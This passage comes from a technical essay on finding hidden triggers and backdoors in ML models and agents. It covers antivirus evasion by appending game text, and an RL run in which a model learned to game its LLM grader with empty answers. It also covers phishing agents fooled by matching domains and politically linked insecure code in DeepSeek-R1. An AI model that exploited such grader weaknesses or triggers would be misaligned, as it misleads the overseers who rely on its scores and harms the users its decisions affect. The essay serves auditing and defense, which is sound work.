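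where $h_l$ is the activity at layer $l$, "ref" is the fine-tuned public model and "sus" is the suspect. The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour.

The method scored the triggers of all eight backdoored models in the study at least 4.8 standard deviations above harmless prompts. It also gave high scores to prompts that only resembled a trigger. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter, which do not set off the backdoor, scored about 6 standard deviations above average on one version of the measure. This helps an auditor, who is much more likely to test a question about Harry Potter than to guess the trigger.

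It is unclear whether this method would find accidental triggers, and there are reasons to doubt it. Networks trained on the same data tend to share accidental triggers, so the public model may have the same trigger as the suspect model and respond to it in the same way. If the trigger is a common word such as "filename", it will also appear in the ordinary prompts, and the public model will learn to imitate its effect. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the unusual behaviour also occurs on common inputs. The method should work best on an accidental trigger that comes from fine-tuning and rarely appears in ordinary text.

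A difference between two models does not prove intent. When researchers compared Qwen2.5, an untampered Chinese chat model, with the version from before its chat training, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first among 518 groups of prompts. A similar comparison of two Llama 2 models showed no such effect. The researchers conclude that the difference comes from Qwen's later training, but not that anybody installed it deliberately.

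### Are natural triggers just adversarial inputs?

By NIST's definition, an input with an accidental trigger added to it is an adversarial example. The dispute is over whether the trigger also reflects something the model learned from its data. A sceptic could object that optimisation will find something that fools almost any network, and that calling the result "natural" wrongly implies that the model learned it from its data.

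Chen and colleagues reply that universal adversarial perturbations do not have to match anything in the data, while natural triggers come from misleading patterns in it. In their view, the search reveals a weakness that the model already had. To support this, they counted how many examples contain each part of three triggers described in the previous section:

| Trigger | Examples containing each part | Dataset size |
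|---|---|---|
| Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice | Token 2, word 312, TYPE 2,867, Operation 7, Choice 0 | 27,318 |
| jupyter_eid | jupyter 84, eid 118 | 251,820 |
| filename | filename 9,218 | 251,820 |

The counts support the reply for only one of the three. "Filename" is common, it appears mostly in examples with the target label, and removing it from a longer trigger weakened the attack. The first trigger fits much less well. CodeBERT cannot have learned to link "Choice" with sound code from a dataset that never contains the word, and it is unlikely to have learned much from two examples of "Token". The total of 27,318 includes the validation and test examples, so the training set may contain fewer than two. Chen and colleagues call this trigger "an adversarially crafted pattern".

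The counts for "jupyter_eid" have a different problem. That trigger works on StarCoder, which they did not fine-tune on the dataset they counted, so the rarity of the two words in that dataset is weak evidence about StarCoder's training data. They also found about 10,900 Python files on the code-sharing site GitHub that contain both words. These files show that programmers use the words, but not that either word is linked to a wrong answer.

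Word frequency is the wrong measure because a word can appear in thousands of examples and be neutral, or in only forty and be heavily lopsided. Better evidence comes from the experiments on what causes triggers, in which triggers transferred between separately trained networks and a biased word contributed to a trigger's effect. Even the transfer is not conclusive, because adversarial inputs often transfer too.

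The objection therefore holds for only some triggers. "Tomatoes" and "filename" are real words that people use for ordinary reasons, while only an optimiser would produce "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice". An attacker can use either kind, so the difference matters more for predicting harm without an attacker. Programmers will rename a variable to "filename" by chance every day but will probably never type the other name. The difference also affects the remedy, because rebalancing the training data can only remove a weakness that comes from the data.

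### When the origin matters to an auditor

A trigger's origin matters little to how exploitable it is. An outsider who knows the trigger and can supply inputs gets the same result whether or not somebody planted it, so the auditor should rate it by how often it works and who can get it into the model's input. Origin matters mainly for urgency, because at least one person already knows a planted trigger and probably intends to use it, while an accidental one may be unknown to everybody except the auditor.

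How a deployer should respond depends heavily on whether the trigger was planted or accidental. If somebody planted it, there may be others, and the deployer has reason to distrust everything else from the same source. Going back to an untampered copy of the model should remove the planted trigger. With an accidental trigger, there is no such copy, and retraining on the same data may well recreate the trigger. Other companies' models may share the weakness if they were trained on the same dataset, so their developers need to hear about it too.

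Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a backdoor in an agent's weights, a poisoned memory file and an ordinary prompt injection can all leave the same record of actions, yet each requires different forensic evidence and a different remedy.

An auditor needs the most evidence to accuse a supplier of tampering. A working trigger is not enough, and neither is a small mask or an unusual pattern of internal activity. Poisoned examples in the training data would be much stronger evidence, as would released weights that don't match the developer's original copy. Without such evidence, the auditor should report the trigger and its success rate, and list its origin as unknown.

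## Accidental triggers found in real systems

Triggers, or weaknesses much like them, have also turned up in a commercial antivirus product and in language models that grade answers, filter email and write code. Some are as strong as any in the experiments on small models. Others are weak or depend on text that an outsider can't normally change.

### Game text in an antivirus product

Cylance's antivirus software used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. Skylight Cyber (2019) reported in *Cylance, I Kill You!* that adding text from a popular video game to a malicious file usually made the software accept it. The software scored files from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless). A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, scored −852 without the game text and 999 with it. The same text worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs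 of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384.

The software ran on customers' own computers, so Skylight Cyber could reverse-engineer it. The network received 7,000 numbers describing each file, many of which depended on which pieces of text the file contained. The software also had a short list of program families that the company treated as exceptions, including an online game. The researchers guessed that the network might favour text from that game too, so they bought a copy to test this.

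This case easily meets the human condition, because the added text never runs and the malicious program works as before. But the trigger is large, at about 60 kilobytes, or roughly 10,000 English words, even after the researchers removed the text that had no effect on the network.

Skylight Cyber suspected that Cylance had retrained the network to stop it from flagging the game, but text from other games worked just as well, which suggests a broader cause. Text that is common in games and rare in malicious programs would count as strong evidence that a file is harmless, much as a word found mostly in bad reviews counts as evidence of a bad review.

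The trick's success rate is disputed. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, cites a reported rate of about 85% and Cylance's own figure of 50%, and considers the effort low for an attacker at either rate. SecurityWeek reported that Cylance prepared an update but played down the problem. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber found that the trick still worked on the home edition. Cylance said it had fixed the business edition, but the researchers couldn't check this.

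### Graders that accept empty answers

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. The grader receives a question, a correct reference answer and the answer to be graded, and outputs yes or no. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that many graders output yes for answers with no content, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that normally introduces a worked solution.

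The researchers discovered this when a training run went wrong. They were training a model with 7 billion weights on 30,000 questions using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, graded the answers. Partway through, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained model's answers were the same short opening phrase with nothing after it. The grader marked about 90% of the model's answers correct.

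The training run was in effect an unintended black-box search for a trigger, and it converged on one input that worked for nearly every question.

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of graders with ten near-empty answers, using five sets of questions that covered topics from school arithmetic to general reasoning. None of the answers was correct, so every "yes" from a grader was a false positive.

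| Grader | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one answer on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

General-Verifier, a model trained specifically for grading, comes closest to having a trigger in the narrow sense. It was tested with ten near-empty answers to competition mathematics questions. One opening phrase fooled it 87.0% of the time and a blank space 50.5%, but none of the other eight exceeded 6%. Llama 3 70B accepted all ten at high rates on the same questions, so it seems to be vulnerable to near-empty answers in general.

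Qwen2.5-72B had high error rates here, although it was right 94.3% of the time on a public test of graders. Its errors here support the earlier suggestion that a large language model can be as fragile as a small classifier when a product uses only its yes-or-no answer.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves, then compare the reference answer with their own solution rather than with the answer they are supposed to grade. Removing the question from the prompt should prevent this. Doing so cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one set of general reasoning questions, so something else must contribute.

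Anyone whose work goes to such a grader can submit an empty answer. But the experiment replaced the whole answer each time, so it doesn't show whether a grader would accept a wrong answer with a stock phrase added. The graders are from 2025 or earlier, and Zhao and colleagues have since trained more resistant ones.

### An email agent whose instructions created the weakness

A deployer can create something close to a trigger without training the model, by telling it what to look for. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested eleven language models as email agents that decide whether to follow a link or block it. The test set had 1,000 legitimate emails and 1,000 phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Litvak tried ten versions of the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions.

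One version of the instructions had the agent rely mainly on whether the sender's address and the link used the same domain, the part of an address that identifies its owner. This rule is sensible for ordinary phishing, where the two domains usually differ. GPT-4o-mini caught an average of 32.8% of phishing emails with six sets of more general instructions. With the domain rule, it caught 93.7% and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate emails.

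However, anyone can register a domain for about $10 a year and use it for both the address and the link. In 73 of the phishing emails, the two matched. These are the average detection rates for the eleven models:

| Instructions | Other phishing emails caught | Phishing emails with matching domains caught |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| Domain rule | 84.6% | 43.1% |

Agents with minimal instructions caught more of the 73 emails than of the others, so the 73 were not unusually hard to detect. The domain rule roughly halved detection of the same emails. A cleaner test would also send each email twice, changing only the domain.

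With the domain rule, Qwen3 caught 94.5% of the 73 emails, GPT-5.2 caught 47.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 6.8%. Each figure is uncertain by 10 to 12 percentage points because there were so few emails. About a tenth of the longer explanations for letting a phishing email through mentioned something suspicious but gave more weight to the matching domain.

The rule also caused models to block legitimate emails. Litvak wrote 100 legitimate emails with links to another domain, as happens when a colleague shares a document through an outside service. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them and Grok 4.1 blocked 89%.

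A matching domain is some evidence that an email is genuine, so this feature is less clearly spurious than "tomatoes". The models were also more or less following their instructions. But an attacker can still exploit the feature much as they would an accidental trigger, and can easily supply it. Real email systems might do better than these agents, which were not told whether the sender's address was authentic or whether the recipient knew the sender. Also, a language model wrote the text of all the emails, although the phishing links were real.

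### Political phrases and insecure code

DeepSeek-R1 is a large open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the security company CrowdStrike (2025) tested whether irrelevant details about a client affect the security of the code the model writes. CrowdStrike wrote 121 versions of a short system prompt for a coding assistant, most of which named a type of client, a place or a group. It ran each version five times on each of 50 coding tasks, for 30,250 requests in all. A second language model rated the code for security flaws.

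Severe flaws appeared in 19% of the programs when no phrase was added, and in 27.2% when the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of "almost 50%", which slightly overstates the relative increase of 43%. The absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points, or about 20 extra flawed programs in 250. The phrase therefore introduced severe flaws into roughly one in ten of the programs that would otherwise not have had them, whereas "tomatoes" flipped nine reviews in ten.

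The Tibet figure may also overstate the effect, because it appears to be the largest of 120 comparisons with the same baseline. With 250 programs per phrase, one or two phrases would show a rise this big by chance even if no phrase had any effect. However, CrowdStrike reports statistically significant results for several phrases, including mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong.

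The rating model is another source of error. A person checked 85 of its ratings, and it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. If it catches a share $a$ of flawed programs and clears a share $b$ of sound ones, the measured difference is

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (a+b-1)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

With both shares at 0.91, the multiplier is 0.82, and a measured rise of 8.2 points would mean a true rise of 10. These errors make a real effect look smaller but can't create one. This assumes the rating model makes the same errors whatever the phrase. If the code mentions Tibet or the Uyghurs in a comment or a page title, the word could also affect the rating model's ratings.

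DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. This effect is much larger than the one on security, but it may be intended, since Chinese law requires AI services to follow official values. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association carried over into the code it writes, but says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

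CrowdStrike also sells security products, including protection for AI systems, so it benefits from reports of hidden dangers in AI. That makes independent replication more important, and the one direct attempt failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz compared two of the phrases with a neutral control on 20 tasks, five times each. A language model again rated the code, and the ratings showed no noticeable difference. A second test, which used 282 samples and an automatic code scanner instead of a language model, also found none.

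The failed replication is weak evidence against the original result. The rating model classified 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a phrase, which left little room for an increase, and 100 programs per phrase are too few to reliably detect a rise of 8 points. The researcher also had no background in security and had to guess at details that CrowdStrike had not published.

In *SecDrift*, a later study of newer models, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) added details about eight industries, including defence and energy, to coding requests. Code scanners flagged 14.0% of programs written from neutral requests and 11.4% of programs written from requests with industry details, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that mentioning an industry does not by itself make code less secure. However, the study did not test political phrases, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote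 code for only 43% of the requests.

Two reports from 2026 describe how the client's nationality affects the code a model writes. According to the OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton found that four Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro and Qwen3-Coder, wrote significantly more vulnerable code when the prompt presented the user as part of the US government. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (Arghire, 2026) reports that code from Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to be hackable when the client was a US defence contractor. If that is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, a baseline of 20%, for example, would rise to just under 24%.

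These findings make it more plausible that details about a client can affect code security, but they do not replicate the Tibet result. Booz Allen Hamilton also has an interest, since it works mainly for the US government. If an effect is specific to American clients, somebody may have planted it, but a difference in flaw rates can't show whether anyone did.

In CrowdStrike's main experiment, the phrase was in the system prompt, which outsiders rarely control. An attacker would need another way to get the phrase into the model's input, such as a comment in a file it reads, and the phrase might have less effect there. The people most at risk are those who describe their own work honestly. A developer building a website for a Uyghur group could get less secure code without any attacker involved.

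### How the cases compare

| System | Strength | Probable cause | Can an outsider supply the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | 50% to 90% of malicious files accepted | Training data, perhaps including a correction for one game | Yes, by adding text to a file |
| Graders | Average of 6% to 81% of near-empty answers accepted, for the graders in the table above | Partly that the grader solves the question itself | Yes, if they submit answers |
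| Email agent | Detection of the same emails falls from 81% to 43% | The deployer's instructions | Yes, by registering a domain |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Severe flaws rise from 19% to 27% of programs | Unknown, perhaps political training | Seldom, because the phrase is in the system prompt |

On this evidence, the DeepSeek-R1 result is the least urgent of the four for an auditor concerned with outsiders, although it is the only one with an obvious political angle. In the other three, an attacker can cause a much larger effect through input the system accepts from anyone.

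Skylight Cyber took a product apart, Zhao and colleagues noticed a failed training run, Litvak looked for a way around a known rule, and CrowdStrike tested a list of phrases it already suspected. None of these discoveries came from trigger inversion. Three of the four started with a good guess about where to look, so their methods would probably miss a word as unexpected as "tomatoes". The cases also can't show how common such weaknesses are in deployed systems, because researchers are more likely to publish searches that find something.

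## Testing one feature at a time with paired inputs

An auditor with only black-box access can use a paired test to check whether a particular feature affects a model's decisions. They write two versions of the same case, one with the feature and one without it, and compare the decisions. CrowdStrike's experiment with political phrases and DeepSeek-R1 worked in much the same way. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, trace the method to correspondence audits, in which researchers send employers fictitious job applications that signal race and gender through the applicant's name.

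Most paired tests cover only features that somebody already suspected. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) also automated the choice of features. They looked for "unverbalized biases", meaning features that systematically shift a model's decisions but that the model doesn't mention as reasons. They used "bias" for any such shift, fair or unfair.

### How the automated search works

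The search needs a set of cases, such as loan applications, and black-box access to the model under test. It works like this:

1. Sort the cases into ten groups of similar ones and take three from each.
2. Show these 30 cases to a second language model and ask which features might sway a decision. This model doesn't see any of the tested model's answers.
3. Have another model write versions of each case with and without each feature. Drop a feature if its two versions often differ in other ways that matter.
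4. Run the tested model on the original cases, and drop any feature that it cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers.
5. Run the tested model on both versions of 200 cases and compare the decisions.
6. Read the model's reasoning wherever the two decisions differ, and drop the feature if the model cites it in more than 30% of those answers.
7. Add more cases and repeat steps 5 and 6 until the evidence is clear or the cases run out.

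Merely repeating a fact from the application does not count as citing it. A language model does the reading in steps 4 and 6, and it agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 samples.

### McNemar's test

Suppose an auditor tests a loan model on 2,500 applications. One version of each says that the applicant belongs to a minority religion, and the other names a majority religion. These counts are invented:

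| | Majority version approved | Majority version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Minority version approved | 1,300 | 224 |
| Minority version rejected | 131 | 845 |

The model approves 1,524 minority versions and 1,431 majority versions. The difference is 93 applications, or 3.7 percentage points.

McNemar's test looks only at the 355 pairs in which the decision flipped. If religion made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $b$ flips in one direction and $c$ in the other, the statistic is

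$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{93^2}{355}\approx 24.4$$

A single test at the usual 5% level requires a chi-squared statistic of at least 3.84. A set of 355 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 224 to 131 about once in a million tries.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor treated the two versions as coming from unrelated groups of applicants, the same approval rates would give a statistic of only 7.2, because differences between applicants would add noise.

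An auditor who tests many features also has to account for false alarms that arise by chance. In the loan task, Arcuschin and colleagues started with 152 features, and 84 remained for the model Claude Sonnet 4 after step 4. If all 84 were irrelevant, testing each at the 5% level would produce about four false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.06% per feature and raises the required statistic from 3.84 to about 11.8. The result of 24.4 is well above that threshold, but the unpaired result of 7.2 is below it.

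Checking the results after every batch gives a feature more chances to pass by luck, so the search requires stronger evidence early on. If a feature needs a result $z$ standard deviations from zero after all the cases, it needs $z/\sqrt{t}$ after a fraction $t$ of them. For 84 features, that means 3.4 standard deviations at the end, 4.9 at the halfway point and about 12 after the first 200 of 2,500 cases. The search also drops a feature when a simulation shows it has less than a 1% chance of ever passing. Stopping early cut the cost by about a third, to $5,043 for the whole study.

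### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3.

| Task | Cases | Features that shifted decisions | Size of effects, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | Gender (5 models), race (5), Spanish (1) | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Loans | 2,500 | Gender (5 models), good English (3), formal tone (2), race or ethnicity (2), religion (1) | 1.5 to 6.0 |
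| University admissions | 1,500 | Race (4 models), gender (3) | 2.6 to 6.0 |

There were 52 findings, with an average effect of 3.4 points. Many are the same weakness measured in different ways. For example, six of the thirteen features in the hiring results concern gender. Every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured minorities.

The religion finding comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The invented counts above roughly reproduce the published effect and its significance. Where the decision flipped, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its answers. In one pair of applications that differed only by a sentence about religious affiliation, the model treated the applicant's debts as disqualifying in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

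The findings on gender and race confirm *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), which found both effects by hand using the same résumés. The effects in that earlier study were larger, at 6 to 12 points, perhaps because the models in the later study reasoned in writing before deciding. The effects of Spanish, good English and formal tone are new findings.

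All of these features are weak triggers. In the invented example, the model rejects 1,069 majority versions. Switching religion gains a net 93 approvals, or about 9% of those rejections, compared with 90% for "tomatoes". But applicants write their own applications, so outsiders can easily supply most of these features.

Newer models may behave differently. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They changed only the applicant's name, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the gap between Black and White names in yes-or-no decisions was −0.2 points, with a 95% range of −0.5 to +0.2. This doesn't prove that newer models have fewer such weaknesses, because the test also differed from earlier ones in using only twelve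 base applications per task and turning off written reasoning for most of the models.

### When the model admits the reason

Steps 4 and 6 make sense for finding hidden reasons, but an auditor looking for triggers should skip them. An outsider can exploit a feature whether or not the model's output mentions it, and some of the features the search dropped had much larger effects than those it kept. In hiring, a statement that the candidate was taking online courses raised acceptance by 18 points compared with a version that showed no motivation to learn. Good English raised it by 21.5 points in a separate test. Both are partly legitimate reasons to hire someone, but anybody can add a sentence about online courses, even if it is false.

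The filter can also make a model appear to have fewer problems than it does. Grok 4.1 Fast had no findings in university admissions, mainly because step 4 removed 87% of the features. Its reasoning often included open speculation about an applicant's race.

### Random variation between runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get different decisions on two runs. Arcuschin and colleagues collected only one answer per version. In the invented example, 131 flips went against the trend. If the feature only ever helps minority applicants, those 131 must be random, and roughly as many of the 224 flips in the other direction are probably random too. A single striking pair, like the one about religion and debts, is therefore weak evidence.

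Random flips also weaken the check on the model's reasoning. Only about 93 of the 355 flips, or 26%, would be caused by the feature. A feature could therefore stay under the 30% limit even if the model cited it every time the feature caused a flip.

Running each version several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how much this helps when comparing two models on a programming test of 164 questions. If the models answer different questions, once each, and get about half right, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Using the same questions for both models lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies when comparing one model's results on two versions of each case. But repeated runs can't make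 up for having too few cases, because they don't measure how the model would treat other applicants.

The results of the whole search also vary from run to run. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the loan task five times with the smaller Gemma model and found a gender effect every time, effects of good English and formal tone four times, and an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. No effect changed direction between runs.

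Their strict thresholds suppress borderline findings, so the number of features they report is a lower bound. They describe their effect sizes as lower bounds for the same reason, but the sizes may well be too high. With 1,600 pairs and a typical corrected threshold, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.6 points. A smaller effect is most likely to pass the threshold when chance has inflated its estimate.

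### Edits that change more than one feature

A paired test measures the effect of an edit, which may change more than the auditor intended. The check in step 3 removed 42% of the proposed features overall and 65% in hiring. To test the prestige of a candidate's school, for instance, the writing model replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college. A preference for the Harvard version could be due to the longer degree.

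Some flawed pairs still get through. In one pair meant to test formal tone, both applicants want a loan for a holiday. The formal version says the holiday will let the applicant's family recharge, while the casual version mentions only relaxing and having "some great times". The model might be responding to the mention of family rather than the tone.

Follow-up tests can distinguish between such explanations. The Spanish effect might have reflected a preference for any second language, so Arcuschin and colleagues compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin in four models, using 200 pairs for each language and model. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points in every model. French and German had little consistent effect, and Mandarin had a large effect in only one model. These differences were not statistically significant after correction, but they suggest that the models respond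 partly to the ethnic or cultural associations of Spanish.

Even an edit that changes a single fact also changes the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of wording using 919 medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender flipped 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, and a plain paraphrase flipped almost as many, 14.1%. They also reanalysed an earlier medical study and found 14 effects that exceeded the random variation between runs, but 12 of these were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

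A fair control has to change about as much text as the edit under test. On one medical question, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered text rose from 5% to 60%. For a single word such as "tomatoes", a good control would be another neutral word in the same place.

This criticism applies more to studies that count all flips than to McNemar's test. If a paraphrase flips 7% of decisions in each direction, the total is 14% but the net effect is zero. Yang and colleagues found a clear gender effect when they measured direction. Changing a biography from male to female shifted two Qwen models away from "professor" and towards "nurse". But rewording can also push decisions in one direction, for example if the rewritten version sounds more polished. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting each text twice, first to change the feature and then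 to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites cancels much of the effect of rewriting.

An auditor should also send the two versions in separate conversations, because a model that sees them together may recognize the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for the name, the models ranked them all equal every time. When asked about the purpose of the request, the models called it a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They never did so when shown a single application.

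The same study shows how easily inputs can end up unpaired. In a side test with a reworded instruction, the Black and White names appeared on different applications, and those with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. The gap shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

### What an average hides

A feature can control the decision in one kind of case and have no effect in others. If it flips 90% of decisions in 2% of cases, its average effect is at most 1.8 points. That is below the smallest effect in the hiring results, 2.7 points, even though the feature is as strong as "tomatoes" in the cases where it works.

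With 2,500 applications, such a feature would flip 45 of the 50 affected applications. If there are also 131 random flips in each direction, the totals are 176 and 131, and McNemar's statistic is $45^2/307\approx 6.6$, well below the 11.8 needed when testing 84 features. Early stopping adds to the risk of missing the feature, because the first batch of 200 would contain only about four affected applications.

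The auditor can find the feature by testing each kind of case separately. Among the 50 affected applications, 45 flips one way and perhaps 2 the other would give a statistic of 39. Sorting existing results into groups requires no more answers from the model, but 84 features and 20 groups make 1,680 tests. This raises the required statistic to about 17, so the auditor may miss a moderate trigger but would still detect a very strong one.

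With this many tests, a group needs at least 17 flips in the same direction to pass, so a group of 12 applications would fail even if the feature flipped every one. The auditor would have to write more cases of that kind. They should also choose the groups before seeing the results, or confirm a suspicious group on new cases, because some group will always look unusual by chance.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) goes further and measures a feature's effect on each decision. It argues that group averages, which New York City requires in audits of hiring software, do not show an employer or a rejected candidate which decisions and factors caused a disparity. It also finds that a bias score is a poor guide if it ignores how close each decision was to the cut-off. An auditor can account for this if the model returns a score or probability. A drop in the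 probability of approval from 95% to 85% rarely flips a decision by itself, but a drop of the same size might in a weaker application.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor tests a feature on 300 independent cases and sees no flips. If the feature flips a share $p$ of such cases, the probability of seeing none is $(1-p)^{300}$. This probability is 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true flip rate is below about 1%.

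This limit applies only to the feature and kind of case tested. A new version of the model or different instructions would require a new test, and an agent that takes many steps needs a more elaborate one. The test can also miss rare weaknesses. If a feature flips 90% of decisions in a group that makes up 0.5% of cases, there is about a one in four chance that 300 random cases will show no flips.

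The cases also have to be independent. An auditor could produce 300 applications by putting 25 names on each of 12 résumés. If the model's response depended entirely on the résumé, these would count as only 12 cases, and the limit would rise from 1% to 22%.

Because some pairs flip at random, the measured net effect is rarely exactly zero. In the invented loan example, 14% of pairs flipped. The auditor can decide in advance how large a net effect would matter, then check whether the data rule out an effect that large. Vohra and Ravikiran did this for a hiring task that involved ranking four candidates. They set the limit at 0.067 places, based on an earlier study's result, and showed that any penalty for Black names was below 0.052 places. Their data on lending and triage were too noisy to rule out a penalty of 0.067.

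A "not significant" result does not show that a feature has no effect. In a later test on the smaller Gemma model, five hiring features that Arcuschin and colleagues had classed as non-significant still raised acceptance by 2 points on average.

Planting a known effect can show what a test misses. When Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial penalties to their triage rankings, they measured a penalty of 0.50 as 0.48 and a penalty of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish penalties of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or reject applicants with certain features, and their search caught 34 of 40 such biases. But the instructions were to always approve or always reject, and the features were already on the list, so this result doesn't show how well the search detects small effects or identifies new features.

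### Features nobody thought to propose

The automated search can only test features that a language model proposes in step 2. The model is prompted to list features that might influence "a malicious or biased human", as general categories rather than exact details. Gender and formal tone fit this description, but "tomatoes" doesn't, because it is too specific and wouldn't bias a human reviewer.

Other methods draw up the list of features differently. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026), the tested model names the features it detects in a text. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), language models compare items two at a time and explain their choices, and a statistical model then identifies which features matter. This method recovered features significantly better than asking a model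 for them directly. But both methods depend on what a model can put into words, and the religion finding shows that a model may leave out a feature that affects its decisions.

To find features as odd as "tomatoes", the auditor needs candidates that weren't chosen for seeming plausible. They could take lopsided words from a public dataset similar to the training data, or run trigger inversion on an open model and try the results on the closed one. Arcuschin and colleagues' search allows hand-picked features, so an auditor can add these candidates and test them like the rest.

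## Finding triggers in language-model agents

The paired tests in the previous section suit a model that reads one case and gives one answer. An agent also calls tools, which are programs such as a web search or a payment system, and acts over many steps. An irrelevant feature therefore has more ways to enter the agent's input and more decisions to affect.

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle invoices from its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice and its attachments, compares them with the purchase order, looks up unfamiliar suppliers on the web, and reads notes it saved about earlier invoices. It then approves the invoice, rejects it or passes it to an employee. Payments above $5,000 also need an employee's approval.

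### What changes when a model acts

A supplier writes the invoice, the file names and the covering email that this agent reads, and anyone can post a review that the web search might return. The agent may also read some of this text again in later cases, for example if it copies a phrase from an invoice into its notes.

The agent also makes more decisions per task. Suppose it makes eight decisions on each invoice, and some feature gives each one a 5% chance of going wrong. If the errors are independent, at least one decision goes wrong on $1-0.95^8$, or 34%, of invoices. An attacker usually needs one particular decision to flip, but a company that wants correct payments needs all eight to be right.

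One error can then lead to others. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which people had marked the first mistake. Agents completed the task in only 30.5% of the runs with a mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed the error. In software engineering and computer use, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. That ratio may overstate the effect of one error on the next, because part of it probably reflects hard tasks, where many steps go wrong for separate reasons.

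The software agents often recovered from their mistakes without identifying them, because feedback from the programs they were running redirected them. An invoice agent gets little feedback of that kind, because a payment to the wrong account goes through like any other.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model trace the errors in 95 failed runs. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Because all 95 runs failed, the figures don't show how often agents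 catch such errors in time.

Neither study looked for triggers. But if ordinary mistakes persist like this, a trigger that flips one early decision could determine the outcome of the whole run.

### Features that sway agents

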